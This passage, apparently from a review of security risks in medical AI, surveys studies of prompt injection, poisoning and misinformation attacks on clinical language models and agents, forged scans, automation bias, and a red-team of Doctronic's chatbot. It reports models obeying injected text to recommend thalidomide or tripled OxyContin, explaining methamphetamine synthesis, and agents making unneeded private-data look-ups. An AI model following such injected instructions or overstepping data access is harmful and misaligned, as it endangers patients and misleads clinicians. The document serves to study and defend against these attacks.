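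False information in the notes, such as a claim that specialists have ruled out an infection, contains no instruction but may change the model's answer as much as one would.

### Thalidomide in pregnancy

Some of the highest success rates come from attacks on the user's own message. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in *JAMA Network Open*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient consults a chatbot. Each conversation had six turns, which covered the complaint, a recommendation, a question about safety and follow-up advice. They tested three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, on each scenario three times with an attack and three times without, for a total of 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls.

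At the third turn, a program added hidden text to the patient's message. The text used the patient's details to make a doubtful remedy seem reasonable in the milder scenarios, and cited invented research or guidelines in the most dangerous ones. The models then gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 3.7% of the controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini failed every time, even recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts but failed in 30 of its 36 conversations. The unsafe advice persisted to the last turn in 69.4% of the attacked conversations.

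The headline figure covers very different harms. In 45 of the 102 successful attacks, the models recommended red ginseng for conditions ranging from diabetes to rectal bleeding. The main danger of that advice is a delay in proper treatment. The persistence figure also includes some advice that the attack may not have caused. In the opioid scenarios, 18 of 36 attacked conversations ended with unsafe advice, but so did 10 of 36 controls.

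The paper also swaps the results for its two harm levels. Each scenario involved nine attacks (three models, three runs). The paper's list of scenarios rates five as "extremely high" harm and four as "high", which gives 45 and 36 attacks, but the text reports 33 successes out of 36 for extremely high harm and 42 out of 45 for high. All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku. Three were in the thalidomide scenario, rated extremely high, and three were in scenarios offering an opioid for a cough or flu, rated high. The success rate for extremely high harm was therefore 42 of 45, or 93.3%, and the 91.7% quoted in the abstract belongs to the high-harm group. The correction is small and, if anything, makes the result slightly worse. The paper is also inconsistent about unsafe answers in the controls, giving four in total but only one when it lists them by scenario.

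In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack on three leading models of the time, using only the thalidomide scenario. It succeeded in all five attempts on each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the controls produced the recommendation. This is good evidence that the larger models could fail, but five attempts per model are too few to establish how often, since even five successes out of five are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 48%.

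The threat model is the weakest part of the study. In the follow-up, malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a bad extension, added the hidden text before the message left the computer. The same code could replace the answer on the screen with any text the attacker liked, which would work every time, however robust the model. Injection also makes the model continue the deception in later turns, but the attacker could do the same by sending the conversation to a different model. Lee and colleagues write that prompt injections "require no privileged access", but controlling someone's browser is privileged access.

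The experiment is more useful as evidence about the models, because it shows that fabricated research in the user's message could make a leading model recommend thalidomide in pregnancy. A patient might paste in such material from a dishonest website, without any malicious software, though the researchers did not test this.

### When the application is the attacker

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, by Yifan Yang and colleagues, considers an attacker with even more control, who builds or alters the medical application itself and adds a line to the hidden instructions it sends with every patient's notes. The researchers tested this on summaries of 200 real discharge notes. They also fine-tuned models on the harmful answers, a form of training-data poisoning.

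| Share of patients for whom the model recommended | GPT-4, before → after prompt attack | GPT-4o, before → after prompt attack | GPT-4o fine-tuned on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Covid-19 vaccine | 100% → 4% | 88% → 6% | 20% |
| A dangerous pair of drugs | 0.5% → 81% | 1% → 61% | 60% |
| An MRI scan | 25% → 89% | 30% → 94% | 97% |

These effects are large, but in the prompt attack the model was following the developer's instructions, as every chatbot product requires. The figures therefore show how a dishonest developer could use a model against patients, but not whether a stranger could do so through a referral letter. The danger is real for anyone who uses a medical chatbot from an unknown maker, because users cannot see the developer's instructions.

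The attack would also be hard to spot from the model's answers. Without any attack, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for all the patients, while Llama-2 70B recommended it for only 8%. A hospital that saw few vaccine recommendations could not tell from that alone whether someone had tampered with the model or the model was just poor.

### Words on a scan

An outsider can more easily gain access to the image. Patients often bring scans from other clinics, sometimes on an unprotected disc, and a model that interprets images also reads any text in them. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four models to describe 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, photographs of melanoma and tissue slides. They added text telling the model to report a healthy organ, placing it in the prompt, on the image itself or on the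 preceding image.

| Model | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed with attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate here is roughly the increase in missed cancers. It excludes cancers the models would have missed anyway, so it is a stricter measure than the 94.4% in the thalidomide study. The tumours were also visually obvious, and models that missed 17% to 41% of them without an attack were already unfit to rule out cancer.

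A radiologist would notice large white letters across a liver, so the tests with tiny or very faint text matter more. Tiny and faint text worked about as well as the obvious version against GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was much less effective against the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33% of cancers with faint text, compared with 58% with high-contrast text.

In a later study by some of the same researchers, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), four models were tested on 100 short surgical clips with questions such as whether a patient was bleeding or a needle was still in view. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate, answered 80% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 45% with misleading text in the prompt, 50% with a misleading caption throughout the video, and 71% with a caption shown only briefly at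 the start.

In one test, the caption stated that the system had detected no bleeding. Gemini's detection of visible bleeding fell from 100% to 77%, although this result is based on only ten clips. With a caption that looked like ordinary device information, detection was 93%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get between the camera and the model. As with the browser, an attacker who controlled that link might find it simpler to alter the model's answer on its way back to the surgeon.

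### False facts, honest or planted

Medical records contain many accidental errors. A mistaken diagnosis can be copied from note to note until it looks like established history. At Mount Sinai in New York, Omar and colleagues (2025) studied how language models respond to such errors. They wrote 300 short cases, each with one invented detail, such as a nonexistent blood test or disease. On average, six models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in about two thirds of their answers, and in under half when the prompt warned them to be careful.

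The same group's *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims. Models accepted about a third of the claims when the prompt stated them plainly. They accepted nearly half of the claims inserted in hospital discharge notes and under a tenth of those from social media.

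These studies are closer to tests of honest error than to tests of attack. Nobody kept revising the false details until they fooled a particular model, and repeating an invented blood test does not in itself change a treatment. An attacker would choose a claim that affects a decision and word it to be believed. The Mount Sinai rates are therefore a fair guide to the errors a careless note might cause, but they probably underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the same access.

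*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false statement would change models' answers to 10,932 medical questions, most of them from exams. The study added one false sentence supporting a wrong option to each question. Across 11 model configurations, models switched to a wrong answer on an average of 51.5% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Among models released in 2026, the rate was 36.1% for GPT-5.4, 39.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini had the highest score on the unaltered questions, so a high exam score did not ensure resistance to false information.

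Some of those changed answers may have been reasonable. When clinicians checked a sample of the questions, they agreed in only 84% of cases that the original answer was still right after the extra sentence was added. Clinicians also judged 34 of 89 model answers (38%) to be wrong in a way that could cause serious harm. This is not a general rate of harm, because 84% of the answers they reviewed were wrong, compared with an average of 62% for all attacked questions.

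False claims attributed to a guideline or other authority changed 69.5% of correct answers, while those attributed to the patient changed only 18.5%. This difference protects against patients who lie only if the application labels each piece of text with its actual author and the model uses that label. In these tests the attribution was just part of the sentence, and a patient filling in a form can write that a guideline or a consultant said so.

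A false claim can mislead a language model without supporting evidence. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared invented clinical evidence with a bare statement that a certain answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the planted answer 21% of the time with the evidence and 49% with the bare statement. This influence was hard to detect from the model's visible replies. On a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of the replies did not mention the bare statement, and 61% of the replies that didn't mention it gave the planted answer.

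Having several models discuss a case did not reliably prevent prompt attacks. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested systems in which language-model agents confer as a team of specialists would. One planted passage changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice in 22% to 61% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 29% and 52% for single models. Every agent had read the same record, so none had an unaltered copy to compare it with.

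Sakib and colleagues then asked the same models to check the planted passage, on its own, against the patient's symptoms and test results. The models rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of the cases where the system had followed it. They had enough medical knowledge to identify the claim as unsupported, but had not used it when answering the question.

### Agents with access to records

An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone reads it. This matters for systems such as Doctronic's, which renews prescriptions in the US pilot. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated hospital where agents question patients, order tests, prescribe drugs and submit bills. A program then checked what the agent had done. The researchers used automated methods to find effective attacks, with goals such as causing a wrong diagnosis, prescribing a needlessly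 expensive drug or inflating a bill.

| Model running the agent | Harmful action with no attack | Indirect attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.9% | 16.6% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 37.5% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.6% | 49.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23.3% | 62.1% | 61.3% |

The first column is important because some of what looks like a successful attack is ordinary error. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored patients' allergies in 60% of the indirect attacks designed to make it do so, but also in 67% of tests without an attack. The two sets of tasks were not identical, so one rate can't be subtracted from the other, but there is no sign here that the attack increased the error rate. The effect of an attack is clearer in other results. For example, GPT-5.4 prescribed needlessly expensive drugs, an error someone could profit from, in 86% of indirect attacks and 10%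 of tests without one.

In one example, the attackers hid a made-up hospital policy in the description of a tool for ordering tests. The agent correctly diagnosed haemorrhoids but ordered a colonoscopy and an MRI that the patient did not need. Changing a tool's description requires access to the hospital's software or its supplier. Across all the fields that Chen, Liu and colleagues tested, attacks worked better through text in tools and add-on instructions than through text in ordinary material such as emails. A patient attempting such an attack who can write only in a form or a message would probably have less success than the averages in the table.

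Agents can also look up private data they don't need. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave five models clinical tasks that did not require patients' names or other identifiers, and a tool that could look them up. Claude Opus 4.8 never used the tool unnecessarily. GPT-5.5 used it unnecessarily in 20.9% of trials with no privacy policy, in 0.5% with a mild policy and in none with the two stricter policies.

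The other three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-Plus, still made some needless look-ups under the strictest policy. When the user falsely claimed approval, they made needless look-ups in 43% to 76% of trials, averaged over the three policy levels. In roughly half or more of the needless look-ups under the strictest policy, the final answer contained no identifier, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed them. Lee, Banerjee and Lee tested only pressure from the user, not text planted in the records, so Claude's perfect score does not show that it would resist a malicious referral letter.

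### How far the older rates still hold

The 94.4% figure from 2025 is a poor estimate of what a stranger could do to a current system, because it came from small models that were already dated and the attack text was in the user's own message. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compared direct attacks in the user's message with indirect attacks through retrieved documents on 13 openly available models. Depending on the model, direct attacks produced answers with potential for severe harm in 64% to 99% of cases, and indirect attacks did so in 2% to 64%.

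Those absolute rates are probably too high. A language model graded the answers, and 27% of its verdicts were unreadable. The researchers counted all of those as harmful. The direct attacks also used exam cases while the indirect ones used questions about research papers, so the attack route may not explain the whole gap in success rates. But three of the four agents in the simulated hospital also resisted indirect attacks better than direct ones.

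The fairest way to see whether newer models are safer is to compare models from the same company in the same experiment.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer images, attack success | Claude 3 Opus: 33% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 40% |
| Discharge notes, dangerous drugs recommended under attack | GPT-4: 81% | GPT-4o: 61% |
| Surgical video, accuracy lost to text in the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 48 points | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 35 points |
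| Simulated hospital, indirect attack success | GPT-5.2: 47% | GPT-5.4: 38% |
| Simulated hospital, indirect attack success | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 52% | Claude Opus 4.6: 17% |

The later model did better in four of the five comparisons, though Opus is also larger than Sonnet. However, Yang and colleagues found Llama-3.3 70B easier to attack than the older Llama-2 models. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, longer reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly harder to mislead and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly easier. Developers have since released stronger models that none of these studies covers.

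Nearly all the tests also used a bare model or a research system, without the filters and tools of a finished product. When Zhou and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web on a set of very hard questions, the share of correct answers that a false sentence could overturn fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. A product that checks its sources may therefore be much safer than the model alone, although attackers could also plant text on any web page it reads.

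Even the lowest rates offer limited comfort if the attacker can try again. Suppose each message to a clinic has a 16.6% chance of misleading its agent, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 in the simulated hospital. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.166)⁵ ≈ 60%.

The true figure would probably be lower, because real attempts would not be independent. A model that resists one message about a patient will tend to resist the next. But an attacker who can see the agent's replies can improve the wording each time.

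## Do doctors notice? Tests with human readers

People often respond to the laboratory attacks by saying that a doctor checks the model's output, and regulation often relies on the same check. Whether it works depends on whether the doctor notices the tampering, whether the doctor reaches the right diagnosis, and whether the doctor overrules a model that gives a different one. A doctor who misses the tampering can still protect the patient. If someone adds invisible noise to an X-ray of a collapsed lung, a radiologist can still see the collapsed lung.

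| What the attacker changes | Can the doctor see the tampering? | Can the doctor still find the right diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible noise on a scan | Rarely | Yes, by reading the scan |
| Disease added to a scan or removed from it | Sometimes | Not from that scan alone |
| The AI's advice | Only by doubting the advice | Yes, from the patient's own data |

### Adding and removing lung cancer

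The best-known test of radiologists used forged CT scans. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds lung tumours to a scan or erases them. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, learns to produce pieces of image while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. This pushes the generator to make better fakes.

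The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the middle, and uses a generator to fill the gap with tissue that matches its surroundings. The generator that adds cancer was trained on 169 real nodules (round growths) between 10 and 16 mm across, and a second generator that removes it was trained on 867 tiny harmless ones. The software then adds noise like the scanner's own and pastes the cube back. When the team instead pasted in copies of real tumours without matching them to the surroundings, a radiologist identified all ten fakes, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

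Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then read 80 complete scans, spending about ten minutes on each. The software had added cancer to 30 and removed it from 30, and the other 20 were untouched. Nobody told the radiologists that any scan had been altered. On the untouched scans, they cleared every healthy patient and missed cancer in one of 30 readings. On the altered scans, they almost always gave the diagnosis the attacker wanted. They thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. One radiologist remarked on noise in a single scan, and none reported anything else odd.

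The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans, asking them to pick out fake, real and removed nodules.

| | Radiologists deceived, no warning | Radiologists deceived, after warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 60% |
| Cancer removed | 94% | 87% |
| Altered scans of each kind | 30 | 5 |

The columns do not measure quite the same thing, because the task changed from diagnosing patients to looking for fakes. The figures for warned readers are also imprecise, because three readers each saw only five scans of each kind, so 60% is nine of 15 readings and 87% is 13. Two of the three radiologists found none of the removals, and one of those two reported four removals that had not happened.

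The paper later gives higher figures for the warned radiologists, 70% and 90%, but those averages include an AI screening model, which could not be warned. The model had won a million-dollar contest for diagnosing lung cancer in 2017. According to the paper's text, it misdiagnosed every altered scan, but in the detailed results it still found cancer in four of the 30 scans where the software had removed it. The detailed results also put the unwarned radiologists' error rate on removals at 90%, not 94%. None of this changes the conclusion much.

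In a sense the radiologists read the file correctly, but it no longer matched the patient. Greater skill at reading scans would not have helped, though an earlier scan or a biopsy might have. An added cancer tends to lead to such checks, since the radiologists wanted follow-up for every one, and a biopsy would find no tumour. A removed cancer leads to no further tests, so it is the change least likely to be discovered later, and it was also the one that warned radiologists were worst at finding.

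Mirsky and colleagues argue that more readers would probably not have changed the results, because their three agreed so closely. But this agreement doesn't show that other radiologists would read the scans the same way. The test scans also came from the same public collection used to train the generators, and forgeries in scans from an unfamiliar scanner might look less convincing.

### Inside the hospital network

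The same team checked whether an attacker could reach the scans. With a hospital's permission, they waited one night for cleaning staff to open the doors of the radiology department, then connected a small computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the PACS. Connecting it took 30 seconds. They could control the device over Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

The researchers scanned a medical dummy to avoid touching patients' data. The scanner sent the images twice, once with no encryption and once over a connection that should have been encrypted but left the contents readable. Within ten minutes, their interception device had also picked up the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The PACS software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

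The network test took place at one hospital, in 2019 or earlier, and the attack needed an intruder on the premises. It is still good evidence against treating a hospital's internal network as a barrier in itself. The radiologists were tested separately, so no radiologist on duty diagnosed a scan that someone had altered on its way from the scanner.

### Can radiologists learn to spot fakes?

A warning helped the CT readers a little, so proper instruction might help more. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. Using images from 1,284 women, they trained a diagnostic model and two GAN generators, one to insert cancerous tissue and one to remove it.

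The altered images changed the model's answer in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally got right (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer worked far better than inserting them, succeeding in 42 of 44 cases compared with 209 of 319. But the model was mediocre even without an attack, missing 30 of 74 cancers.

Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were genuine or fake. They made no diagnoses, so the experiment covers only whether doctors can see tampering. Each radiologist first judged 436 images, half of them fake, and then studied 100 examples showing a genuine mammogram, its altered copy and the difference between them. They then judged 440 new images.

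| Reader's experience | Fakes identified, before → after instruction | Genuine images identified, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |
| Average | 46% → 49% | 83% → 78% |

Zhou and colleagues' results hardly support their conclusion that education "showed promise". Average accuracy over all images was 64% both before and after instruction. The radiologist with 13 years of experience found more fakes mainly by calling more images fake, including real ones. Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved, and the least experienced one got worse. The two slowest readers were also the two least accurate before instruction, so extra time did not obviously help either.

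However, the instruction was very basic. The readers went through the examples with nobody to explain what to look for, and a real course might do better. They also saw the mammograms at reduced resolution, which could have hidden some of the generator's mistakes.

### X-rays made from a written description

Faking a scan in 2019 took a collection of real scans and the skill to train a network, but by 2025 anyone could ask a chatbot for an X-ray. In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues (2026) showed 17 radiologists from six countries 154 X-rays of various parts of the body, 77 of them generated by GPT-4o. The radiologists first rated the quality of the images and gave diagnoses, without knowing what the study was about. Seven of the 17 (41%) noticed that some images were AI-generated.

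Once the radiologists knew that some images were fake, they sorted real from fake with 75% accuracy, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. On a second set of chest X-rays, half of them from a specialised generator called RoentGen, accuracy was 70%. According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a statement from the society that publishes the journal, years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than others. The statement also lists signs of a fake, such as overly smooth bones, overly symmetrical lungs, and fractures that look too clean. It gives 62% to 78% as the range of scores on the RoentGen images, but the paper's abstract gives those numbers as the confidence interval around the average, so individual scores may have varied more.

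JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images. High accuracy on the fakes is a problem, because an "accurate" reading of an invented fracture means the doctor reported the fracture the forger asked for.

In a second study, *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had newer image generators from OpenAI and Google draw diseases described in real radiology reports. In half the cases, the generator worked from text alone. In the other half, it also received a normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age, and added the disease to that. Four radiologists, who knew they were looking for fakes, judged each image.

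| Generator | Fakes identified, text only | Fakes identified, starting from a real X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 48.7% | 30.2% |
| Google's | 63.5% | 37.8% |

Forging an image from a real X-ray is closer to what an attacker inside a hospital would do, because the result has to pass for a particular patient's. The readers also found these fakes the hardest to detect. They rarely agreed on which of these images were fake, so a second reader would catch some that the first had missed but would also add false alarms.

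X-rays made from text alone suit a different crime, making fraudulent claims. Mickael Tordjman, lead author on the earlier study, mentions lawsuits over invented fractures. An insurer or court may have no earlier scan to compare with, and the claimant chooses which images to submit. A hospital usually has more to compare with, but none of these experiments gave readers the patient's earlier scans. Wang and colleagues did show the readers some missed fakes again, each beside a genuine X-ray of the same disease, and detection improved. But the readers knew that one of the two was fake, so they would have been right half the time by guessing.

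### One forgery among ten thousand scans

All these experiments used a much higher share of fakes than doctors would see in a hospital. Altered images made up three quarters of the first CT test, half of the mixed mammogram sets, half of the GPT-4o set and four fifths of Wang and colleagues' test.

As with the filter for medical misinformation, most alarms will be false if the thing sought is rare. The four radiologists who read for Wang and colleagues identified 45.0% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 7.6% of the real X-rays. Suppose a department handles 10,000 X-rays and one is forged. At the same rates, its radiologists would have a 45% chance of catching the forgery and would raise the alarm over about 760 genuine images:

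10,000 × 0.076 = 760

That is roughly 1,700 false alarms for every forgery caught. No department could investigate so many, and its radiologists would soon stop reporting their suspicions. In practice they would probably demand stronger evidence before calling an image fake, which would lower both the number of false alarms and the 45% detection rate.

Tests with many fakes also give readers practice that a radiologist who meets one forgery in a career would not get. In the mammogram study, the radiologist with seven years of experience recognised 60% of genuine images as genuine in a set with no fakes, but 94% once fakes were mixed in. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the readers were learning what the fakes looked like.

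The published rates are probably also too high because the readers were under less time pressure than doctors at work. They had no queue of waiting patients, and the mammogram readers could take as long as they thought reasonable. On the other hand, a hospital doctor can examine the patient and order another test. Those options help most with reaching the right diagnosis, which is a better aim than recognising forgeries by eye.

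### Following advice that is wrong

When an attack changes only the AI's answer, the evidence for the right diagnosis is still available, and the patient's safety depends on whether the doctor overrules the AI. But people tend to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in which 44 doctors each worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers had planted serious errors in that advice. Although all the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted the advice. If the errors affected only those who did, the effect on them was about 1.4 times the average difference between the groups.

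In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. Wrong explanations had much less influence on people with more clinical training, but they still had some.

Both experiments concern advice that happens to be wrong. An attacker could have the AI argue for the wrong answer and respond to the doctor's doubts. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 225 doctors from 42 countries, using anonymised cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of brain injuries and similar emergencies. All the doctors knew the field. Every doctor used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions. One set made the model steer them towards the correct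 option, and the other towards a harmful one. A panel of experts had agreed on both options beforehand.

| | Model steering towards the correct option | Model steering towards harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Doctors who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51), or about one extra harmful decision for every two decisions the doctors made. This is a very large effect, and unlike the results of most of the image studies, it does not depend on a handful of readers. More experienced doctors were not clearly safer. This need not contradict the skin study, which compared doctors with people who had no medical training, whereas everyone here was a doctor working in a familiar field.

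Of the 190 doctors who made at least one harmful decision, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI, and the other 49 reported something unusual. Only two doctors suspected that the model was systematically steering them.

The 47-point difference is between decisions made with a model pushing towards harm and decisions made with one pushing towards the right answer. Doctors working without AI would probably make more harmful decisions than the 2% made with the helpful model, so the increase in harm relative to having no AI is likely to be somewhat smaller. The doctors also judged cases on a screen, without a nurse or colleague to object.

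The attacker in this experiment controls the model's instructions, as a dishonest developer or a compromised supplier would. The 49% is therefore an estimate of what happens once an attacker has that control, and does not measure how easily one could get it.

In the experiment, 35 of the 225 doctors avoided harm every time they were given the harmful model. That is more than chance would predict. The doctors made 2,485 decisions, or about 11 each, so if half came with the harmful model, each doctor faced five or six of those. If each of those decisions had carried an independent 49% risk of harm, only about five or six doctors would have avoided harm every time. Either some doctors were much harder to mislead than others, or doctors were much harder to mislead on some cases than on others. Finding out which would help hospitals decide how to organise the check.

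A doctor who records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends something close to this for trainees. This precaution should help against invisible noise and corrupted advice, but not against a fake tumour added to the scan, and it can't be used where an agent acts without a reviewer.

Even a doctor with an independent opinion may hesitate to act on it. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that researchers have found that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who suspects the model is wrong but cannot prove it therefore has a personal reason to go along with it.

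## What has been seen in deployed systems

The doctors who followed harmful AI advice in experiments were judging cases on a screen, with no patient waiting. There is much less evidence from products in use. The 2024 ransomware attacks on the health companies Ascension and Change Healthcare locked up computers but did not corrupt a model's answers. Researchers have tested a few products that are on sale or open to the public. They have also found flaws that an attacker could use, but have not learned whether anyone has. The most complete public record concerns an AI system that renews prescriptions.

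### A chatbot that renews prescriptions

On 6 January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, a New York start-up. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the country's first state-approved programme in which an AI system can legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived the requirements under its "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials suspend rules for a company during a trial, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

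ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how a renewal works. The patient confirms their identity on a website built for the programme. The chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to a Doctronic doctor.

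Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out the three phases the state planned. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after it is sent. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample. In every phase the system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, which US law restricts because people misuse them.

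### The tripled dose

Three days after the announcement, Mindgard, a London company that sells AI security tools, began testing Doctronic's public chatbot. The chatbot is a separate service that gives medical advice to anyone and can refer them to a doctor for a video consultation. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* reports that the researchers found the weaknesses on the first day.

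They got the chatbot to disclose about 60 pages of its hidden instructions, then used direct prompt injection to make it accept their own text as official updates to those instructions. Most of the updates posed as notices from invented health authorities, and one posed as a press release announcing that Utah's AI office, which is real, had lifted all safety restrictions on AI. The chatbot then repeated a false story about Covid-19 vaccines, recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal, and explained how to make the drug.

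In the finding that matters most for patient care, one invented bulletin raised the standard starting dose of OxyContin, a brand of the opioid oxycodone, to 30 mg every 12 hours, three times the usual amount. The researchers then posed as a man with chronic back pain who wanted only the standard dose, and asked to see a doctor. The chatbot recommended the 30 mg dose in a SOAP note, the usual format for recording a consultation, which Doctronic sends to the doctor before the video call. The dose would look to the doctor like the AI's own recommendation, with no sign that the patient had planted it.

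Mindgard's researchers used test accounts, did not disturb any real consultation and did not request a prescription, so nobody knows whether the doctor would have noticed the dose. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, the first news report, described the result as tripling a patient's prescribed dose, but the note recommended a new prescription at three times the normal starting dose.

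Two other findings concern the software around the model. The site stored the note and supplied it to the model as medical history in the same user's later chats, where the false dose reappeared without further manipulation. An ordinary feature of the website also let users back into conversations that the safety filter had closed.

Mindgard contacted Doctronic on 23 January and sent a full description the same day. A staff member replied that she had passed it on. Two days later an automatic message closed the request. Mindgard wrote again to say that the problem remained and that it intended to publish, and an automatic message again closed the request. Mindgard published on 3 March.

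Doctronic did not deny the results. Matt Pavelle, its co-chief executive, accepted that a chatbot can be made to produce unsafe text but disputed what that implies. If Doctronic had denied the results, there would be reason for caution, because they came from a company that sells security testing and gains from alarming findings.

### The company's and the state's reply

In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Pavelle responded that the renewal system is "structurally different" from the chatbot Mindgard tested. It takes the drug from the patient's records, checks the dose against outside clinical databases, and can renew only drugs on a fixed list of 190. He told Axios that all of Doctronic's programmes exclude controlled substances, regardless of what a conversation or note contains. Utah's AI office agreed that Mindgard's findings do not reflect the system in the pilot. Peter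 Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version exists.

If the description is accurate, it answers the OxyContin finding well. The request would fail because the drug is a controlled substance, it is not on the list, and the patient has no earlier prescription to renew. Ordinary program code can enforce all three rules even if a user manipulates the language model. Pavelle said a researcher might get the chatbot to say it will prescribe something, "but it's not actually doing it".

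His claim that Mindgard's work was confined to a single session is weaker. He is right that it changed nothing for other users, but Mindgard reported that the stored note carried the false dose into the same user's later sessions. He also said that a licensed doctor reviews every prescription issued outside Utah, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because that doctor receives the note.

### What a test of one part shows about the whole

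Mindgard showed that a patient's words could corrupt Doctronic's public chatbot and that the corruption reached a document meant for a doctor. It did not show that anyone could obtain a drug. The result's relevance to the renewal system depends on the harm in question. The table compares the OxyContin case with a more ordinary one, in which the system renews a permitted drug that the patient should stop taking.

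| Safeguard, if it works as described | Tripled dose of OxyContin | Permitted drug that the patient should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled substances excluded | Blocks it | No effect |
| Fixed list of drugs | Blocks it | No effect |
| Existing prescriptions only, with no change of dose | Blocks it | No effect |
| Check for drug interactions | Might flag it | Catches only known interactions with recorded drugs |
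| AI passes difficult cases to a doctor | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Doctor approves every renewal (first phase only) | Probably blocks it | Depends on what the doctor can see |

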